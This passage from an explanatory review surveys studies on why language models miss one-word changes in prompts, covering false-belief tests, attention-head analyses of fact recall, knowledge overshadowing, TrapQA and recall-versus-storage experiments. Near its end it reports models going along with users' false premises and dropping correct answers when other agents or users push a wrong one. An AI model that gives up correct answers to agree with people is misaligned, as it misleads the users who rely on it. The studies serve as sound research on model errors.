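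Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is harder than judging one. This is surprising, because a model could judge each answer separately and then choose the more doubtful one. They rely mainly on the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of the answers it flags that are actually wrong. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.67 when judging one answer to 0.53 when comparing two. However, the scores for the two tasks do not seem comparable. In the comparison task, Gemma 3 12B has an accuracy of 71% but an F1 score of 0.48 for both kinds of answer, which is impossible if every reply chooses one of the two. Accuracy is the safer measure, and it fell for six of the nine models and rose for the other three.

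GPT-5.2 did fairly well in the side-by-side test by Catalán Gris and Gerdes. That model is newer and the statements were much shorter, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that testers should not assume either format is always easier.

To score the third task, Wang and colleagues compared the passage A that the model quoted with the passage B that the annotators had marked:

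overlap = (characters in both A and B) / (characters in A or B)

An attempt to locate the error counted as correct if its overlap with the marked passage was at least 0.5. Of 5,826 wrong attempts to locate a replaced term, 61% pointed to something unrelated to the error, such as another technical term, and about 91% had no characters in common with the marked passage. A model can be right that an answer contains an error while pointing to the wrong words, so a tester who wants to know whether it detected the changed word should ask it to quote the error as well as give a verdict.

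Models also struggled to repair errors when the prompt marked the replaced term. GPT-4o restored the original in only 28% of cases, though this figure may be too low because the scoring accepted only the exact original wording. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help models judge single answers. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when the prompt included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. This is weak evidence about newer models, which are trained specifically to reason at length.

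### Who holds the belief

Instead of changing the claim, a tester can change who believes it. Here is an invented pair:

- I believe that Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie. Do I believe that Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie?
- Mary believes that Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie. Does Mary believe that Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie?

The answer to both questions is yes. Neither is about whether the Curies divorced, so changing "I" to "Mary" doesn't change the answer. The answer would still be yes if the belief were true.

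*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of this test. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. In the table, the figures on true and false statements come from the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), and the figures on beliefs come from IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and models released after it.

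| Task | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a true statement | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Rejecting a false statement | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Acknowledging another person's false belief | 79% | 95% |
| Acknowledging the user's false belief | 52% | 62% |

The newer models were much better at judging false statements, but they still often failed to acknowledge a user's false belief. They were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief introduced by "I believe" than a true one. For beliefs attributed to somebody else, accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The models tended to correct the fact instead of answering the question about the belief. IEEE Spectrum reports that the reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 consistently scored above 90% on checking facts, but that all the models struggled with users' false beliefs.

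This is almost the opposite of the failure that Chen and colleagues found, where models left false premises uncorrected because the user wanted something else. The correction is also easier to defend, because people who say "I believe that the Curies divorced" often want to know if they are right, and a model may have learned to treat the phrase as a request to check. The best reply to the first question would probably be "Yes, you said so, but they never divorced". The failure matters more when the belief itself is the subject. Nature Asia gives the example of mental health care, where acknowledging a patient's false belief can be important for diagnosis. These results cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold for the latest ones.

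### Which words cause the most errors

The rates in these studies cannot be ranked against one another, so comparisons within one study are more useful. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52% of its answers after a negation, and the newer models in the belief test failed to acknowledge 38% of users' false beliefs. But the first figure excludes questions that the model originally got wrong, and the tasks have little in common.

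In *ReFACT*, most models located negated sentences more often than replaced terms. The gap was 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 56 for Llama 3.3 70B. The scoring may explain some of this gap, because the correct passage was the whole sentence for a negation but only the term itself for a replacement. A model that always quoted the whole sentence would often get credit only for the negations. The repair task doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that negations are easier for models. Wang and colleagues left negations out of that task because models could reverse them almost perfectly. GPT-4o restored only 28% of the replaced terms.

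By contrast, GPT-5 had particular trouble with negation in the tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, which edited the task itself. The two findings are compatible, since Wang and colleagues asked models to find or repair a false statement, while Otmakhova and colleagues required them to change their own answer. Models may be fairly good at spotting a "not" that makes a statement false and worse at following one in a request. None of these studies systematically swaps one relation word for another, so it is unknown how well models would handle a change from "marry" to "divorce".

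## Why a changed word can fail to change the answer

When a model answers "1895" to both Curie questions, the word "divorce" probably has some effect, but too little to change the answer, as the results of Zhou and colleagues for "not" suggest. Researchers have looked for the reason both inside models and in their training text.

### Attention heads and logits

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In most layers, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, using weights that determine how much comes from each token. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the starting vector and everything the components added.

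From the vector at the end of the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z of that token) / Σ exp(z), summed over all tokens

Only the differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 4 higher is about 55 times as probable. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit for "1895" is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component directly contributed to it.

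### Adding up support for an answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this method to study how models complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They also split each attention head's contribution into the part that came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and the part that came from the relation words ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if the subject's part was on average more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

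Subject heads raise the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do some of both, and the MLPs mostly behave like relation heads. Italy gets the highest total score because every source raises its score, even though no single source may be enough. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3. The number passes if its total is above 1.5, so it needs both points.

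Subject heads can also supply facts other than the one requested. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raised the score of "basketball". When the model was asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, it ranked France first, Belgium second and the city of Paris third.

Most of the evidence comes from the model Pythia-2.8b. Subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding some components that lowered the answer's score. The balance varied with the relation. Removing the direct contribution of the relation heads raised the model's prediction error by 710% for "is in the country of", but by only 11% for "has the primary macronutrient of". Removing the subject heads raised the error for the macronutrient relation by 191%. The words that specify a fact can therefore have very little effect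 for some relations, even though they matter a great deal for others.

The study used 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, none of which had dates as answers. It included only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens, so its findings apply more to successful recall than to errors. Chughtai and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but they describe the boundaries between head types as somewhat arbitrary and do not claim to have found every mechanism.

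### A toy sum for the Curies

The additive account can reproduce the failure on the Curie pair, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the couple's names add 4 points to 1895 and 3 to 1906, and the verb adds the points in this table. The last column gives each year's probability if these are the only two candidates.

| Verb | Year | Points from names | Points from verb | Total | Share |
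|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 1895 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 98% |
| Married | 1906 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2% |
| Divorced | 1895 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 62% |
| Divorced | 1906 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 38% |

Changing the verb to "divorced" reduces the lead of 1895 over 1906 from 4 points to 0.5. "Divorced" favors 1906 by half a point, but the names favor 1895 by a full point, so 1895 remains the most probable answer. That would change only if the verb favored 1906 by more than one point.

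Even then, the answer would be wrong. "They never divorced" is not among the candidates, because the names and the verb raise only the scores of years. For the model to correct the question, something else in it has to raise the score of a token that can begin a correction, such as "They". If "They" scored 4 points after the divorce question, it would have a 19% share against the two years, and at 6 points it would have 63%. The toy sum doesn't include a source for those points.

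The relation heads in Pythia-2.8b raised much the same answers for every subject, and here the answer is a year whether the verb is "married" or "divorced". So these heads alone could not give 3 points to 1895 and none to 1906. Those points would have to come from components that combine the verb with the names, such as mixed heads.

Chughtai and colleagues found a more complex version of this in the larger Pythia-6.9b. One head took information only from the words "plays the sport of", yet it raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked information about the name from reaching those words, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every player. An earlier head had evidently passed the player's sport to those words.

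If this account is right, a change from "marry" to "divorce" should be harder for a model than a change from "year" to "city". Relation heads can favor cities over years without using the names, but they can't distinguish a wedding year from a divorce year without them. Yoon and colleagues' results fit this account, because models that changed their answer after "not" nearly always gave another answer of the right kind, but their test did not compare relation words.

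### Combinations of words that bring up an answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give an explanation that doesn't divide the prompt into a subject and a relation. They look for subsequences, which are words or parts of words that appear in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. For example, "year … Marie … Pierre" is a subsequence of both Curie questions. The strength of the association between a subsequence s and an output o is:

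Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears in the output | s appears in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output)]

The probabilities refer to all the prompts that people might write. If an answer appears in 1% of outputs overall but in 20% when the prompt contains s, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.

One prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but Olmo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, continues with "Elton John". Adding "He never watched the Lion King" makes this answer more likely despite the word "never", because the film's title is associated with Elton John, who wrote songs for it. Kassner and Schütze's misleading words had a similar effect on BERT.

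For a complete prompt, Sun and colleagues add up the associations:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s), summed over the subsequences s in the prompt

The formula assumes that the subsequences occur independently of one another, both in general and among the cases in which o appears in the output. Neither assumption is realistic for words that usually occur together, such as "Marie" and "Curie". If each word raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 20%, the formula multiplies 1% by 20 twice and gives an impossible 400%. Sun and colleagues present the sum as an aid to intuition. They also prove that a transformer, the type of network used in these models, can represent subsequences almost separately, but they construct its settings by hand, so the proof doesn't show whether training produces such a network.

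The formula still suggests that a model should repeat the same mistake confidently when the wrong answer has a much stronger association than the right one, and that its answers should vary between attempts when the two are about equally strong. In the invented results for Charles and Diana, model A fits the first case because it always gave the wedding year, and model C fits the second because it gave several different years.

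To find the words responsible for an error, Sun and colleagues start with a prompt and the false phrase the model produced. They make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with tokens that have similar vectors. They measure how strongly each remaining token is associated with the false phrase, keep the 20 strongest, try adding another token to each, and repeat.

In Olmo's vocabulary, the tokens closest to "born" include "died" and "married", and the closest to "before" is "after". A one-word test can therefore change the fact in question by swapping words that start out with similar vectors, although later layers may separate them.

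To test a subsequence, the researchers built new prompts by filling the gaps around it with random tokens or with text from another language model. When the subsequence was half as long as the original prompt, the false phrase returned in 46.5% of cases on average for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% for Olmo. The best competing method reached 19.8% for Llama and 27.5% for Olmo. On prompts with a false premise, such as a request for two continents whose names contain the letter "v", the rates were 18.7% for Llama and 57.6% for Olmo, so a few words were often enough to reproduce Olmo's error, while Llama's usually depended on more of the prompt.

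Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could also check where the associations came from. They searched roughly 400 million documents and calculated what share of those containing each trigger also contained the false phrase. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation does not prove that those documents caused the errors, but the associations are probably related to the training text.

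### Common facts that crowd out rarer ones

Training text is uneven. Thousands of pages may mention a couple's wedding for each one that mentions their divorce. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argue that such an imbalance can make a model answer as though part of the prompt were missing. They call this knowledge overshadowing. If a prompt contains conditions A and B, then A overshadows B when:

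P(answer | A and B) ≈ P(answer | A)

In the question about the Curies, A would be the names and the request for a year, and B would be the word "divorce". Zhang and colleagues found examples of the effect in an Olmo model. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein.

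They then trained models on invented facts, so that they could control how often each one appeared. Some of the training questions came close to one-word contrast pairs, such as "who is a renowned physicist until 20?" and the same question with "is not". Each version had its own answer, but the version without "not" was between 10 and 100 times as common. They measured the error with this ratio:

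R = P(common answer | rarer question) / P(common answer | common question)

When the imbalance rose from 10:1 to 100:1, R for Llama-2-7B rose from 72.7% to 83.0% on the negation questions and from 45.7% to 70.5% on questions about the dates of invented events. The training data contained no false statements, so the errors did not come from misinformation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, fitted a formula to this pattern. They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, and varied the imbalance P, the relative length L and the model's size S one at a time. Each had the same kind of effect:

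R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values with a zero are fitted constants. In the first formula, raising the imbalance from 10:1 to 100:1 increases R by as much as raising it from 1:1 to 10:1. This can't continue indefinitely, because a model can't be wrong more than 100% of the time. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Llama-2-7B had already reached 100% at 100:1.

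Relative length is the quantity most relevant to one-word edits:

L = (number of shared tokens + number of distinguishing tokens) / number of distinguishing tokens

If each word is one token, the question "In what year did Marie Curie divorce Pierre Curie" has L = 9, because only one of its nine words, "divorce", distinguishes it from the question about their wedding. If three words distinguished it and the other eight were still shared, L would be about 3.7. If the formula also applies to natural questions, one-word edits are the hardest kind, and they get harder as the question gets longer.

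The evidence that larger models make more of these errors is weaker. Averaged over the four imbalances in the 2024 experiments with random tokens, R was 90.3% for Llama-2-7B and 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model, which has 160 million parameters, but these two models differ in more than size. Among Pythia models alone, R was almost the same at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters (77.3% and 78.4%) and rose to 82.1% at 2.8 billion. The largest model in the 2025 study had 13 billion parameters, so applying the trend to a leading model of 2026 would be a guess.

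Overshadowing also explains wrong answers about Charles and Diana's divorce better than wrong answers about a divorce between the Curies. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes overshadowing as a conflict between dominant and subordinate knowledge that share a common background. Charles and Diana's wedding and divorce fit this description because both happened to the same couple. The Curies never divorced, so there is no divorce date for their wedding date to suppress. A model may still overlook the word "divorce" in their case, but the training experiments did not test this, since every question in them had an answer.

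### Relations that invite a guess

A model can also give a false year by inventing one rather than confusing two facts. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models invent answers more often for some relations than for others. They wrote 200 questions for each of 15 relations, all about made-up subjects. One was "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" The right response was to decline, so any specific answer, such as "United States", counted as an invention.

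They call a relation linear if one simple formula can convert the model's vector for a subject into its vector for the answer:

predicted answer vector = W × subject vector + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. Lu and colleagues fitted them on three-quarters of a set of real facts and tested them on the rest. Their score is the average of:

cos(predicted answer, true answer) − cos(subject, true answer)

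Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score means the formula's result is much closer to the answer than the subject's own vector is. In their examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the one between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62.

Models invented answers more often for relations that were more linear. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and was 0.58 for a Mistral model with 123 billion. Lu and colleagues suggest that a formula that works for any subject will also produce a plausible answer for one that doesn't exist. Consistent with this, models' wrong answers about real subjects were more often plausible when the relation was linear. When the models did answer, they were also more accurate on linear relations,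 so the same structure may improve answers about known subjects while leading to invented answers about unknown ones.

The correlation of 0.58 is imprecise because it is based on only 15 relations, and its 95% range is about 0.1 to 0.84. A simpler explanation is that some relations have fewer common answers and are therefore easier to guess. Lu and colleagues found that linearity predicted inventions beyond simple measures of how easy the answers were to guess, but they say they could not fully separate the two factors. They describe their result as a correlation, not proof of a mechanism.

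### Where the explanations differ

In each of the first three explanations, several parts of the prompt support an answer, and an answer's strong link to the shared words can outweigh the effect of the changed word. Sun and colleagues treat overshadowing as a case of their theory. Relational linearity addresses a different problem, in which the model has no relevant fact. The predictions in this table follow from the explanations, but the studies did not test them on pairs such as "marry" and "divorce".

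| Explanation | Expected wrong answer | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive recall | Another fact about the same subject | The subject's links are strong and the relation word adds little |
| Subsequence associations | Whatever the strongest combination of words brings up | The prompt mentions something closely linked to a wrong answer |
| Overshadowing | The answer to a more common question | The training text covers one fact far more than the other |
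| Relational linearity | A plausible guess | The subject is unknown and the relation is linear |

A tester can already use the obscure couple in the earlier probe set to tell guessing from the other explanations. To test overshadowing, the tester could add a couple whose divorce received far more coverage than their wedding. If overshadowing is the cause, the model should make the opposite error and give the divorce year when asked about the wedding.

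The tester could also add a true but irrelevant sentence to the divorce question, such as "The Curies shared a Nobel Prize in 1903." If the answer changed from 1895 to 1903, that would support the association account, though the model might have copied the only year in the prompt. Leaving out the date would avoid that problem.

Model size is another point of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts more errors in larger models, but the results from Pythia-6.9b suggest that larger models may combine the subject and the relation more effectively, which could reduce errors. Both effects might occur, and neither study measured them together.

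These studies provide little direct evidence about frontier models. Sun and colleagues traced errors systematically in Llama and Olmo, and included GPT-4o only in selected examples. Chughtai and colleagues examined the internal calculations of much smaller models. Yoon and colleagues found that current models such as Claude Sonnet 5 give the same answer after "not" is added, but that alone does not establish which explanation is right.

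A more direct test would copy part of the model's calculation from one member of a contrast pair to the other. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) did this in *InversionView* with a tiny model trained to count letters. They changed one character in the input, then replaced individual attention outputs from the original run with those from the changed run. Two outputs, one feeding into the other, accounted for the whole change in the answer. Doing the same with "marry" and "divorce" could reveal which components respond to the verb and which keep "1895" as the most likely answer. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial systems.

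## Whether a failure shows missing knowledge

A model that gives a year for the Curies' divorce may never have learned how the marriage ended. It may have learned this but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it but failed to apply it to the question. It may also have gone along with the question because the user asked for a year, as models did when Chen and colleagues placed false premises inside routine tasks. The wrong answer looks the same in all four cases, so the tester needs follow-up questions. The questions in this table are invented, and each should be asked in a new conversation.

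| Explanation | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | "How did Marie Curie's marriage to Pierre Curie end?", asked alone and then after a biographical passage that stops just before the answer | Wrong both times |
| Learned but not retrieved | The same two questions, then the divorce question after the sentence "Pierre Curie died in 1906, still married to Marie" | Right at least once on the first two, and a correction on the third |
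| Retrieved but not applied | The divorce question after the same sentence, with an invitation to point out mistakes | Still a year for the divorce |
| Went along with the question | The divorce question after the same sentence, with and without the invitation | A year without the invitation, a correction with it |

An invitation to look for mistakes could also help the model retrieve the fact that Pierre had died. Because the prompt already states that fact, a correction that appears only after the invitation suggests that the model was going along with the mistake.

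### Stored facts that models fail to recall

The passage in the first follow-up is modeled on a test by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the page's text up to the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first concert, and which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club). A model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

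GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without extended reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions rather than from failed retrieval. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four recall questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others and with or without the page's text. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% (0.9⁴). Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

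Comparisons between groups of facts are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones. Most models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the page introduced the two names, unless they could choose from four answers. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

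The Curies' case is slightly different, because a model may have to use the fact that they were still married when Pierre died to infer that they never divorced.

### Recognizing an answer without being able to give it

A model can also recognize a fact before it can produce that fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated each fact in ten ways and contained no questions. The models learned to judge whether a statement of the fact was true before they could supply the missing name. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to supply the name before they lost the ability to judge the statement.

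In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each fact and continued training. The models then produced only the new answer, but accepted both the old and the new when asked to judge them. A model that has read about a couple before and after their divorce might also accept both that they are married and that they are divorced, so a tester should ask about both claims.

GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. At low reasoning effort, it produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy at judging scores is:

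0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84

Guessing explains some of the difference. A model that knew half the scores and guessed the rest would judge 75% correctly. If the two judgments about a game are independent, the model gets both right 70% of the time and accepts two different scores about 10% of the time.

More reasoning effort made little difference to how often models produced the right answer in these tests. Calderon and colleagues found large gains, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared levels of effort. The two studies also tested different kinds of facts. Recalling a band's early history may help a model name the club where the band first played, but few related facts would help it produce a basketball score.

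A correct "No" to "Did Marie Curie divorce Pierre Curie?" is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct account of how the marriage ended.

### TrapQA

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make mistakes even when they can answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Its test, TrapQA, has two parts, the larger of which asks models to choose between two similar scientists.

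One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society. This fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, but the question also says that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer must be Witten.

Hu and colleagues took the Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and looked for the most similar pairs. Gemini wrote the descriptions and decisive facts, and ChatGPT helped filter out faulty questions, leaving 2,925. Each model also answered two yes-or-no probes in separate conversations, such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. The two probes form a contrast pair, since they differ only in the name and have opposite answers.

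The researchers ran four model families at two reasoning settings each, without web search. In the main test, the prompt gave only the two names and the description. A second version added both scientists' profiles.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors | Errors when both probes were right | Errors with profiles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 2.62% | 0% |
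| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | None | 37.23% | 34.46% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | On | 10.56% | 6.04% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.15% | 2.59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 6.25% | 0% |

Guessing between the two names would give a 50% error rate. Gemini's low error rates may partly reflect its role in writing the questions. In 36% to 80% of all errors, depending on the setting, the model had answered both probes correctly, and in at most 5.5% it had answered both incorrectly.

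These figures probably overstate how often the models knew both facts, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning made 159 errors after passing both probes and 133 after passing exactly one. If every failed probe in the second group was a wrong guess, there would be about as many right guesses, and these could account for most of the 159 errors. By the same calculation, lucky guesses could account for all such errors by Claude at high reasoning and by DeepSeek Reasoner, but for only about a quarter of Gemini's.

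This estimate is close to a worst case, because a model that fails a probe may have a firm false belief rather than be guessing, which would mean fewer lucky passes. Wording each probe in several ways would give a better estimate. The current evidence that models still make errors when they know the relevant facts is good for some settings and weak for others.

In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 made errors on 11.4% of 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, which suggests that the problem is not limited to scientists.

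The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices. Hu and colleagues illustrate these with someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. In one item from the test, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Error rates on the 500 questions were 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

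Missing facts are an unlikely explanation for these errors, because the prompt contains the information that should decide the answer. The errors look more like failures to apply it. Some may also reflect unclear wording, because the researchers removed questions that made the constraint too explicit. The reader has to infer, for example, that the tractor is not already at the ramp.

### What a separate probe proves

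A serious objection to separate probes is that a correct answer to one does not prove that the fact was available when the model answered the original question. "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" requires one judgment about one person. The longer question contains two candidates and several details that fit both, which may lead the model to recall other facts instead. The theories of additive recall and subsequence associations also predict that recall depends on the rest of the prompt, and Calderon and colleagues found that models could produce a fact in one context and not in another.

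The results with added profiles support the objection. The models made almost no errors when given the profiles, so they could compare the candidates and apply the decisive fact. Their errors without the profiles look more like failures to retrieve that fact than failures to apply it, even if the models could retrieve the same facts for the probes.

The best reply is to claim only that a model has learned the fact if it answers the probe reliably, in several wordings and without guessing. That rules out "never learned" as an explanation for its failure on the original prompt, so teaching it the same fact again may not help.

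To tell whether the model failed to retrieve the facts or failed to apply them, the tester can ask both probes and then the main question in one conversation. If the error disappears, the problem was probably retrieval. If the model answers that Einstein won the prize and Witten didn't, but still picks Einstein, it failed to apply facts it had just given.

With open models, researchers can also look for the fact inside the original calculation, as Davide and Collovà did with Minerva. This gives more direct evidence than a separate probe.

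### A theorem about shortcuts

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem about how a common association can prevail over the correct answer. They describe a model as identifying a key k, a feature of the prompt that indicates what it is about, and then retrieving a task t, such as a relation associated with that key. The probability of answer y to prompt z is:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z, k, t), summed over all keys and tasks

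Let k* and t* lead to the correct answer y*, and let kₛ and tₛ lead to the shortcut answer yₛ. The frequency of a key and task in the training text is π(k, t). The theorem is:

P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z, kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z, k*, t*)] ≳ 1

The symbol ≳ means "at least approximately". Under the theorem's assumptions, the shortcut answer is about as probable as the correct one or more probable, and its advantage grows with how much more common its association is in the training text.

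The assumptions do most of the work. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of the two keys should depend on both their frequency and the evidence in the prompt:

P(kₛ | z) / P(k* | z) = [π(kₛ) / π(k*)] × [P(z | kₛ) / P(z | k*)]

Hu and colleagues assume that the last ratio, which represents the prompt's evidence, is 1. They make a similar assumption about tasks. They also define the shortcut as the more common association and assume that it produces its answer with at least as much confidence as the other association does. Together, these assumptions guarantee that the model favors the shortcut's answer.

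Suppose, with invented numbers, that the association leading to the Curies' wedding year is 50 times as common as the one leading to a correction, but the word "divorce" raises the odds of the correction over the year by a factor of 100. The correction should then be twice as probable as the year. The theorem assumes this factor is 1, so the changed word has no effect.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption applies to the case where the two keys rarely occur together in the training text. In an extension, they allow the evidence to multiply the weight of each key and task by anything from 1/B to B. Shortcuts are then certain to have the greater total weight if they are more than B² times as common as the correct associations, or more than 100 times as common if B is 10.

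Neither result shows that real models are in such a regime, and the researchers did not measure the frequencies in the models' training text. They measured the scientists' fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia pages. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, but every model setting had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. For GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, the rates were 8.2% and 13.5%. The researchers suggest that associations between a scientist and a particular award or institution matter more than general fame, which is plausible but untested.

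A one-word contrast test could check the assumption more directly. Changing "never received the Nobel Prize" to "eventually received the Nobel Prize" would change the correct answer from Witten to Einstein. A model that didn't use the prompt's evidence would give the same name both times, so its pair accuracy would be zero. The existing results already make it unlikely that models generally fail to use this evidence. Gemini answered up to 97.5% of the questions correctly, and the more common association is very unlikely to have matched the right scientist that often.

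### Whether a correct answer survives pressure

Models sometimes abandon answers they have given reliably. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts. When the model was then shown a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Missing knowledge cannot easily explain this drop, since the model had just answered each question correctly 30 times.

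Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is more secure when the model also knows related facts. They collected 2,000 facts about science, the arts, society and sports, with about eight related questions for each. Their neighbor-consistency score is:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always gets the main question right and answers three related ones correctly 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is about 0.69. If it always gets any one of the related questions wrong, its score is zero.

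In the main experiment, the researchers used facts that each model had answered correctly every time. They compared the highest-scoring 35% of these facts with the lowest-scoring 35%. Other agents then either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person or thing. The table shows how far accuracy fell.

| Model | High-scoring facts | Low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
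| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

These drops are much smaller than the one in the pilot. In a related test, Qwen3's accuracy was still 81% on high-scoring facts and 62% on low-scoring ones when all the other agents gave the wrong answer. The pilot's 33.8% figure may therefore depend heavily on its setup. All the accuracy figures in the main tests exclude refusals.

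Another model rated the high-scoring facts as better known and easier, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with about 4 for the low-scoring facts. The score may therefore partly measure how much text about a subject a model was trained on, rather than whether knowing related facts protects an answer. Comparing high- and low-scoring facts that are equally well known would help separate the two.

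Changing an answer when several others disagree can be reasonable, especially if the fact is obscure, but it is harder to defend for a well-known couple like the Curies. A tester could ask how their marriage ended, first with no other context and then after several invented users have mentioned a divorce in 1903. If the model answered "with Pierre's death" the first time and "in divorce" the second, it would have abandoned a correct answer to agree with the users.

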